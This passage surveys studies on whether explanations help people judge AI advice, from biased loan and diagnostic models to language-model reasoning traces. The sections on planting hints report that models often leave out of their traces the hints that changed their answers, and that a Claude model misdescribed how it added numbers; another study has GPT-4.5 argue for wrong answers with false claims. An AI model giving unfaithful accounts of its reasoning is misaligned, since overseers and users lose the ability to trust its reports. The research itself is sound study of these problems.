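All these experiments tested whether people can judge individual pieces of advice. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge a flawed model as a whole. They trained a model made of many decision trees to recommend loans, using census data in which far more men than women had high incomes. In testing, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

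In the first part of the study, 438 people looked at the model's decisions on the same seven cases, each with an explanation. In one case, a man and a woman were otherwise identical, but only one got the loan. Each participant saw one of six displays, which the researchers had adjusted so that each input had the same importance in all six. Participants answered factual questions about the model, such as which input mattered most, then rated how much they trusted it.

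| Display | What it shows | Average comprehension | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars for each input's effect | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Credits as a stack of arrows | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | Credits along a single bar | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | Credits in a coloured table | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of what happens if one input changes | 23.9 | 58.3 |
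| Anchors | A rule that fixes the outcome | 23.0 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most after seeing the two displays they understood least. The comparison is a little unfair to the ceteris-paribus profiles, because some of the questions were about which inputs mattered most, and the profiles' designers never meant them to show that. They do show what would happen if an applicant's details changed, which SHAP's credits often can't. But individuals who understood the model better also tended to trust it less, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.28).

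People who understood the model probably trusted it less because they could see that it was biased. When Kaufman and colleagues controlled for how biased each participant thought the model was, comprehension was no longer significantly linked to trust. So these participants had a good reason to distrust this model, and understanding a model doesn't make people distrustful in general.

Three further experiments with another 380 people tested this more directly. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small.

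In the first, the researchers let some participants see exact numbers when they pointed at the ceteris-paribus graphs. Comprehension rose by 0.68, perceived bias rose by 0.22 and trust fell by 0.26. A designer who judged the graphs by users' confidence would have removed the numbers, even though comprehension was higher with them.

In the second, some participants saw the biased model and others saw one that the researchers had trained to treat men and women, and older and younger people, more equally. Both groups had a display designed to be easy to understand. People trusted the fairer model more, by 0.44. The husky experiment had no such comparison, so this result adds evidence that people with a clear explanation can trust a better model more than a worse one. The decisions themselves may explain some of the difference, though. A participant who sees a man get a loan and an otherwise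 identical woman refused could suspect bias without a chart, and nobody saw the two models without explanations.

The most worrying result came from the third experiment, in which the model stayed biased and the researchers changed only the display. One version was as simple as they could make it. The other was busier, with extra graphs that appeared when people pointed at an input. People understood the two about equally well, but those with the busier display perceived less bias in the model and trusted it more, by 0.20. The effect is small, but a company could use it to increase trust in a biased model without changing the model or lying.

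People also trusted the model significantly more when they thought it would give them a loan. The loans were imaginary, and the study measured trust by questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted differently. The study also used a bias that is easy to recognise. Some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory, apparently because sex was among its inputs. People might have more trouble recognising a bias they had never heard of.

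### What the reviews of many experiments find

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in how well people made decisions with an AI, whether or not it gave explanations. Because a meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, it is less likely to be skewed by one odd task or unlucky sample. Explanations may still have effects that cancel out. We would expect an average near zero if they helped people accept right advice but made them worse at rejecting wrong advice, as on Bansal's beer reviews.

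The evidence on trust is just as mixed. Kaufman and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations raised people's trust in a model's accuracy, and others in which the accuracy people observed affected their trust more than explanations did. In the loan experiment described at the start, interactive explanations raised trust, but in the hotel experiment LIME's highlighting left it unchanged.

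Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Explanations and other designs meant to improve such reliance had mixed results: seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Explanations that listed important features or gave examples generally made no difference.

These studies also share a weakness. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people, often doing tasks unrelated to their work, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Someone paid a few cents for each correct guess about a stranger's hotel review has little reason to study the AI's explanation and little knowledge to judge it with, while a doctor reading a sepsis alert has more of both.

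## What explanations do to the judgement of doctors and other experts

The argument that explanations give grounds for trust assumes that competent people recognise bad reasons. People who can't spot a fake hotel review are a poor test of that assumption, but researchers have also tried explanations on doctors, psychiatrists and sleep technicians, who know their subject and make similar judgements in their work.

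### Heat maps that showed the fault

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients whose lungs had suddenly begun to fail and saw their test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

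The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then six with predictions from an AI. Three of these predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and three came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) mentions another that was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people.

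About half the participants also saw a heat map on the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the prediction. The accurate model's maps highlighted relevant parts of the lungs. The biased pneumonia model's maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, and the biased heart-failure model's maps highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these faults obvious and expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the predictions.

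Participants working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, with the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model and heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

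With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They might therefore have lowered accuracy slightly, or restored more than half of what the biased models had taken away. But accuracy clearly remained below the level participants reached without AI. If most of them had recognised the fault and ignored the prediction, one would expect it to return to that level.

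The heat maps helped about as much with the accurate model (1.5 points) as with the biased ones. If participants had used the maps to decide which predictions to believe, the maps should have helped much more with the biased models, because ignoring those models would have saved about 11 points.

### Why seeing the fault wasn't enough

Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. With the pneumonia model, a doctor who sees highlighted bones has to realise that the model used them, that bone density indicates age, and that the model is therefore relying on the patient's age. If she doesn't realise that the model used the bones, she just sees an odd picture. She might also blame the heat map instead of the model, with some reason, because some heat maps of this kind barely change when researchers destroy what a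 network has learned.

The model's use of age is a problem because the doctor already knows how old the patient is. Even if she works out that the model is doing this, she may not see age as a bad reason, since older people do get pneumonia more often and excess weight does raise the risk of heart failure.

Suppose a doctor has considered an 82-year-old's age, symptoms and X-ray and thinks the chance of pneumonia is 50%. The model also predicts pneumonia. Across all patients, it does so four times as often for people who have pneumonia as for people who don't, because people with pneumonia tend to be older. If the doctor treats the prediction as new evidence, her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. But if the model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80, it would have done so for this patient whether or not the patient was ill. The chance is still 50%, and the doctor reached 80% by counting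 the patient's age twice.

This fits The Hospitalist's report that the biased predictions mainly reduced participants' *specificity*, their ability to recognise that a patient doesn't have a disease. Participants mainly erred by diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

The students in the husky experiment did much better at noticing the snow, but the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked, while Jabbour's participants were trying to diagnose a patient. The students also saw the same fault across a set of ten photographs, whereas each clinician saw only three biased predictions.

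The study was an online survey of clinicians who treat patients in hospital, and half of them were 34 or younger. Specialists who look at X-rays every day, such as radiologists, might understand the heat maps better. The result is therefore strong evidence about the clinicians who would receive such predictions on a ward, but weaker evidence about experts in medical images.

### Choosing an antidepressant

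In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested explanations given in words. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists had already rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0).

The clinicians made five choices alone and 12 with recommendations that they believed came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. For one patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, they recommended venlafaxine, which guidelines advise against in such cases.

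Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had one of three kinds:

- A *placebo* explanation merely stated that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.
- A *feature-based* explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to it.
- A *heuristic-based* explanation gave relevant rules of thumb for prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

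Without any recommendation, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with one.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation, the kind most like the three reasons on the sepsis screen. They scored significantly lower than they did alone, but not significantly lower than with wrong recommendations that had no explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish Jacobs and colleagues' conclusion that explanations can make overreliance worse, although they may be right. It does give a good reason to doubt that listing features protects clinicians from bad advice.

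The clinicians were almost as confident after a wrong recommendation as after a right one. They rated their confidence in each choice at 3.67 out of 5 when they chose alone, 3.65 after a right recommendation and 3.62 after a wrong one. They did rate wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones, at 3.40 compared with 3.52, so they had some sense of the difference.

With recommendations they averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. They would have scored 0.667 by always accepting the recommendation. But the scoring was strict, since it measured agreement with five specialists from the north-eastern United States, and reasonable psychiatrists can differ over which antidepressant to try.

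### Eight people who score sleep recordings

Neither experiment gave experts much time with a real system. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals for about five and a half hours each. Their job is to analyse overnight recordings of sleeping patients, and all had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. In the study they marked *arousals*, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea.

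The participants used two versions of an AI. The "black box" only marked likely arousals. The transparent version also showed its confidence, the threshold it applied and the parts of each signal that had influenced it. Participants either saw the AI's marks from the start or marked the recording themselves first and then used the AI as a check.

On a ten-point scale, the eight participants rated their trust in the transparent AI at 8.8, slightly higher than their confidence in their own manual scoring (8.4). They rated their trust in the black box at 7.3. They gave the transparent AI's explanations 8.5 for plausibility, and all eight said they understood them completely.

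Whether this trust was deserved depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. The researchers used two standards: a consensus of the participants' unaided marks and those of the clinic where the recordings were made, and the clinic's marks alone, which came from the same source as the AI's training data. The scores below combine the share of real arousals someone found with the share of their marks that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. They cover both versions of the AI and come from the recordings that participants first marked alone.

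| Standard | Participants alone | AI alone | Participants with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' consensus | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Clinic's marks | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

After consulting the AI, participants had about 47 more marks each on average. About 30 of the additional marks were right and 17 wrong by the clinic's standard, compared with about 13 right and 34 wrong by the consensus. Kraft and colleagues conclude from the consensus results that participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

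The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. A bad reason for marking an arousal is hard to recognise when competent people disagree about what an arousal looks like.

The study's best result for explanations came when participants used the AI as a check. By the clinic's standard, they reached 90% of the AI's own score with the transparent version and 69% with the black box. But everyone used the transparent version on one patient's recording and the black box on another's. The researchers adjusted for this by dividing participants' scores by the AI's. When participants had the AI's help from the start, their unadjusted score was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58), and the adjustment reversed the order. Explanations may well have helped, but one recording per condition is too little to show that they did.

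A chart of the AI's most important signals surprisingly put breathing movements and pulse at the top, although official guidelines say an arousal must be visible in the brain waves. One participant wrote that the AI's data differed greatly from what a person normally looks at, and another wanted it to give more weight to brain waves. The participants still found the explanations highly plausible. This could be reasonable, since breathing and pulse often change when sleep is disturbed. The researchers also warn that the importance their method assigns to some signals could be wrong.

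Kraft and colleagues identify misplaced trust in only one of the eight participants. This participant said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, and accepted so many of its suggestions that false marks, judged against the consensus, rose from 156 to 236. Yet in another part of the study, the same person looked only at the AI's suggestions, accepted nearly all of them and came closer to the clinic's total than anyone else. This worked because the AI happened to do well on that recording.

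### Explanations from language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed patients from radiological images either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. A diagnosis without an explanation raised their accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (interval −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of alternative diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (interval −4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was statistically significant. A diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no advice, which was statistically significant.

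This is the most favourable result for explanations given to experts, because the step-by-step version also beat the diagnosis without an explanation. One possible reason is that a physician can check a written step, such as a finding of fluid around the left lung, against the image. The heat maps in Jabbour's study showed participants where to look, but not what the model had detected there.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how the gain came about, though. The explanations might simply have persuaded physicians to accept more of the model's advice, as at hospital A.

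Having a language model to consult doesn't necessarily improve doctors' reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stanford HAI, which identifies the model as ChatGPT-4, reports that it scored about 92 on its own. The physicians could have asked it for reasons at any time, but the trial didn't test whether they did or whether the reasons helped. Newer models are much more capable, so ignoring their good advice does more harm, but their greater capability doesn't by itself help doctors recognise bad advice.

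### The charge of false reassurance

Two well-known critiques from 2021 had already warned that explanations could reassure doctors without helping them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current methods can't show whether an individual prediction is sound. For example, a heat map might highlight part of a lung because the model detected the cloudiness that suggests pneumonia, or because it responded to the edge of the heart or a quirk of the X-ray machine in the same area. The doctor can't tell which, so she tends to assume that the model responded to what she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues wanted hospitals to rely on thorough testing of the model instead.

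In a related argument in *Science*, Boris Babic and colleagues said that a post-hoc explanation gives people a substitute for understanding, because it describes a second, simpler model rather than the one that made the decision. They argued that regulators should care more about evidence, including clinical trials, that a medical AI is safe and effective than about whether it comes with explanations.

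Jabbour's results support the critics' conclusion for a different reason. Ghassemi and her colleagues worried about maps that look right despite a hidden fault, but participants in Jabbour's experiment followed the predictions even when the maps looked wrong. So a developer can't solve the problem just by making explanations more faithful.

One reply is that explanations have exposed real faults in models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. If religious visits became more or less common, its predictions could be wrong, and doctors might act too late or treat patients unnecessarily.

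This case is a good reason to think explanations are useful even when a model has been tested. The pattern was real in the data, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, so the model could do well in a test at any hospital with similar practices.

But someone found the priest by studying the model, not by reading a score at a bedside. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors examine how a model behaves in general. The disagreement is about how useful one explanation is to a doctor with one patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* recommends that clinicians take a central part in evaluating models throughout their use, much as they report the side effects of drugs. That seems sensible, because a group that reviews hundreds of cases could notice a pattern that a doctor can't see in one.

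Another reply is that the evidence against explanations comes from studies of poor ones. A heat map is a crude way to convey a reason such as "this patient looks old", and a plain sentence might have alerted more of Jabbour's participants. The result from radiology makes this plausible. It is still unclear whether a plain sentence would also help doctors reject a wrong prediction, especially if the reason it gives is a real risk factor.

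### Which kind of expertise helps

Judging an explanation requires knowledge of the subject, because only someone who knows where pneumonia appears on an X-ray can object to a highlighted spine. Jabbour's participants had that knowledge, but it wasn't enough. More experience doesn't seem to make explanations more useful either. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. The experts may have needed no help, or the beginners may have been more willing to take advice.

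Knowing how the explanation works should help more directly, since people who misunderstand a heat map can miss what it reveals, but the evidence is thin. In the survey of data scientists, more experienced people were harder to fool with scrambled explanations. But among Jacobs' clinicians, those who said they were more familiar with machine learning chose slightly worse treatments and were slightly more confident. Only 5% of the choices made by those who called themselves extremely familiar matched the recommendation, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. The more familiar clinicians may have known enough to distrust models in general without being able to tell when this one was right. A fifth of the sample claimed to be extremely familiar, which seems high for a group made up mostly of psychiatrists in 2019, so the ratings may partly reflect how sure of themselves people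 were.

Having time to check seems to help if people form their own opinion first. In the sleep study, participants came closer to the clinic's total when they marked a recording before seeing the AI's suggestions than when they had the suggestions from the start. They undercounted by about 24 percentage points less, although the recordings again differed. Marking first took about twice as long, and explanations roughly doubled the time again. Six of the eight participants preferred to have the AI from the start. Even with the slower method, participants accepted many suggestions that were wrong by the experts' consensus.

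Extra time helps doctors judge an explanation only if they can check it. A doctor who reads "high lactate" beside a sepsis score can confirm the lactate level from the patient's blood test in a minute, but more time at the bedside won't show her whether it produced the score.

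## Reasons that language models give in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which a doctor can check more easily than a heat map. Suppose the sepsis alert came with a paragraph saying that the patient's lactate had doubled since the morning and that infection was the most likely cause. The doctor could check each step against the record, but even a sound medical argument might not describe what triggered the alert.

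### The trace, the summary and the justification

Many current language models write a long text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Unlike SHAP's credits, the trace can affect the answer, because a language model produces each word from all the words before it. But the answer may also depend on something in the question that the trace leaves out, or may already be settled before the model starts writing.

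Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users their models' reasoning traces, only what seem to be summaries. Even if a trace is faithful, its summary can leave out the step that mattered.

A *justification* is text that a model writes after the answer. It comes too late to have influenced the answer, so it is a post-hoc explanation, and it can be wrong even about simple things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how a Claude model added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add the ones, carry the one, add the tens. It had presumably learned that description from people's writing, and learned to do the sum separately. (The researchers read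 the internal paths with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, so their own account may be incomplete.)

### Planting a hint

Tracing a computation like this is slow work, so researchers usually test reasoning traces from the outside. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the standard method:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
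3. If the model switches to that answer, assume that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switches where the trace acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

A hint might be a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its trace contains only chemical reasons for B, the trace has left out a cause of the answer.

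Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the figure below 20%, perhaps because the rates varied and the two papers summarise them differently. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a reader who took length as a sign of openness would have been misled. When further training made models exploit hints more often, their traces still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

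One weakness of the method is that a model might switch to the hinted answer by chance, especially on a question it couldn't already answer. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint, and leaves them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

Tests that use wrong hints may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. On the sepsis ward, a doctor's order for a blood culture is a helpful hint. A language model could raise an alert because of the order, then write a convincing paragraph that attributes the alert to lactate.

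### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Across 498 questions, the models switched to a hinted answer 10,276 times. Their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These rates are much higher than Chen's. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his main judge, another language model, used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

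The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young's main judge decided whether the trace depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second method counted any trace that contained telltale words and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Source of the hinted answer | Main judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
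| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The expert's opinion shows the difference best. Almost every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but the main judge classed only about half as relying on him. The others presumably mentioned him but gave other grounds for his answer. It is hard to say whether such a trace is faithful, and other researchers use different criteria. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts a trace as faithful if it picks an option because "it seems to be the expected answer", while *CRoS* requires the trace to acknowledge the hint's influence explicitly.

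So there is no single figure for how faithful traces are. But all these studies found some traces that left out the hint, and a reader who sees only the trace can't tell which ones they are. The main judge gave the lowest rates for an expert's opinion and the model's own earlier answer, which is worrying because patient records are full of colleagues' opinions and earlier assessments.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the visible answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they recognise in the trace. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a short reply has no room to mention the hint.

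### When the model needs its trace

The hint test is demanding for traces in one respect, because a model can copy a planted letter without writing anything down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared simple hints with complex ones that required a calculation. For example, a hint might give the answer as the remainder when 15 is divided by 4, with 0 standing for A, 1 for B and so on. The remainder is 3, so the hint points to D. If a model has to write out the calculation to use the hint, the trace will reveal that it did so.

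An earlier study by Scott Emmons and colleagues found this pattern, and the new study confirmed it in 11 models. The new study tested each model only on questions it could already answer, because a model that can't answer a question may use any hint. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this restriction roughly halved how often the model used the complex hints.

The best argument for reading traces is that a trace should be most revealing when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. By the same reasoning, traces may become less revealing as models learn to do more without them.

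Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its trace by changing the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes experiments that made a model answer early or removed steps to see whether the answer changed. The paper's own method inserts errors and checks whether the rest of the trace follows them. Young reports that in an early study of this kind, the trace's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

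### Finding the steps that matter

Even if a trace did produce the answer, a reader still has to work out which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model from each point in its own trace, usually 50 times, and counting how often it reached the same final answer:

advantage of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before the step

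In its trace for one geometry problem, the model expressed two similar doubts. The first, that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, had no effect on the chance of its final answer. The second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, because one coordinate did have the wrong sign.

Steps like the second were rare. In the smallest model, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. The researchers asked other language models to find these steps from the text alone. The best did better than random guessing but reached only about a ninth of the score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Judges that the team trained for the job improved a lot on traces that led to wrong answers, where 55% to 60% of their most confident picks were correct, compared with only 8% to 16% on traces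 that led to right answers.

Nobody asked people to try, and the models that wrote the traces were small by current standards. The other 98% of steps may still matter. If a model would have done a piece of arithmetic anyway, writing it down doesn't change the odds, but the answer may depend on that arithmetic.

Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 accounts of everyday disputes in which most readers had blamed the author, sometimes adding a hint that the author was not to blame. The model took the author's side 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it. The share of traces with at least one step that mattered fell from 58% to 15%. In most traces with the hint, the model argued at length for a verdict that was already almost certain.

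### Eight exam problems

An unfaithful text could still help a reader judge whether the answer is right. To test this, Palod and colleagues showed high school graduates answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most competitive engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they couldn't easily check the answers themselves.

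Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and had to say whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a basic fee. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One group also saw the full reasoning trace.
- One group saw a summary of the trace, which another model had written.
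- One group saw a one-sided justification. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.
- One group saw DeepSeek V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

The paper reports how many judgements were correct and how many of the right answers people accepted. Because half the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

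wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted + 100% − 2 × accuracy

When people saw the trace, for example, they accepted 76.0% of right answers and judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, so they accepted 55.2% of wrong ones (76.0 + 100 − 2 × 60.4).

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 56.5% |
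| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 64.0% |
| One-sided justification | 75% | 58% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72.4% |

(The paper also gives the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by no more than 1.5 points.)

### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures for the trace fit that conclusion poorly. With the trace, people accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than with the answer alone, and wrong answers only 2 points more often. The gap between the two rates grew from about 8 points to 21, the same increase as with the arguments for and against. For the doctor at hospitals A and B, the gap didn't grow.

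The phrase fits the one-sided justification better, since people who were given it accepted more wrong answers than any other group. But even with that justification, the gap grew to about 17 points.

All of these differences could be due to chance, though. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 13-point increase in the gap has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way. The drop from 53% to 47% in wrong answers accepted, when people saw arguments for and against, has a margin of about 14 points. The paper's results don't include significance tests. So the study doesn't show that traces are uninformative or that two-sided arguments work better.

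The best choice also depends on how often the AI is right, as it did at the two hospitals. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and 90% of the AI's answers were right, people with the trace would judge 73% of answers correctly, and people with the two-sided arguments would judge 66% correctly. If only 10% were right, the figures would be 48% and 55%, so people with the two-sided arguments would do better.

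The last column of the table shows whether participants said, after each problem, that the text had helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They were least likely to say this of the trace, followed by the summary, although these were the only texts that came from the AI's own working. They were most likely to say it of the one-sided justification, which a different model had written on request. People who used the confidence criterion to choose between these texts would have picked the one least connected to how the AI had reached its answer.

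Finding a trace helpful also wasn't a good sign about the answer. From the paper's figures one can work out how people judged the answers in each case:

| Opinion of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 53% | 22% |

People accepted nearly every answer when they thought the trace had helped them understand the AI, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't. This is what one would expect if the feeling of understanding worked as Trout's stopping rule, but it doesn't prove that the feeling made them careless. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

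### Arguments for and against

Two-sided arguments are still promising because they let a reader compare the two sides. Palod and colleagues liken them to peer reviews, which list a paper's strengths and weaknesses for an editor to weigh.

Their example is an integral that the AI had solved correctly. The case for the answer worked through the calculation. The case against it was that someone could misapply a symmetry rule, forget to halve the result or get a sign wrong. Those mistakes are possible, but the solution contained none of them. A reader who noticed that the objections were only hypothetical might rightly have become more confident, but a less careful reader might have seen a list of problems and rejected a correct answer.

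That may have happened to people who knew the subject. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged 80.0% of cases correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. Among participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time, those who saw both sides did better, at 64.0% compared with 47.4%. These groups are even smaller, so the pattern is only a hint. Bansal's larger experiment with balanced explanations found no gain in accuracy.

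### Length, sources and contradictions

Larger differences might come from what a text contains. Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading them. Their main finding (2025), which Palod and colleagues cite, is that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. They also found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was.

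Length is therefore a cue that a developer can change without improving anything. Palod and colleagues suspect that justifications persuade so well partly because developers train models to write what people approve of.

According to Palod's summary, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. They also found that people relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contained inconsistencies. A reader can check a source, and she can notice that two sentences contradict each other without knowing anything about the subject. If a wrong explanation is consistent, she doesn't get that warning.

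Łajewska and Balog asked people which of two answers of unequal quality they trusted more, then showed them the same pair with truthful notes. For a weak answer, these might disclose that no source supported it or list the points it had missed. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 of 300 with them. The notes helped more with factual questions than with matters of taste, where some participants said they didn't care about sources.

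Only 21 people took part, and six of them made most of the judgements. The notes also came close to being instructions on which answer to choose. They described the evidence for the model's answer, which a reader needs to judge whether to believe it, but not how the model had reasoned.

### An assistant that is always wrong

People who read many explanations from the same assistant might learn whether to believe it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology students first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

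In each of the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with whatever the student had said at the start. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind. "Feedback" means that the students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
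|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to discount the bad assistant, although it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to whether students followed it, even after four conversations full of bad arguments.

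In the experiment with confident students, they had been right and the assistant was wrong every time. Students who saw only a line saying which answer the assistant recommended changed their minds 17% of the time. Those who had a conversation with it changed their minds 42% of the time, so giving reasons more than doubled the rate at which the assistant misled people.

Students could sometimes tell good arguments from bad ones. The first conversation was always about a question on which they felt confident. In the first two experiments, the assistant persuaded them in that conversation 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the fifth question in those experiments, where they were unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. This agrees with Grimm's view that the sense of a good explanation is reliable only if a person already has true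 beliefs to test it against.

In the questionnaires, students without feedback rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally.

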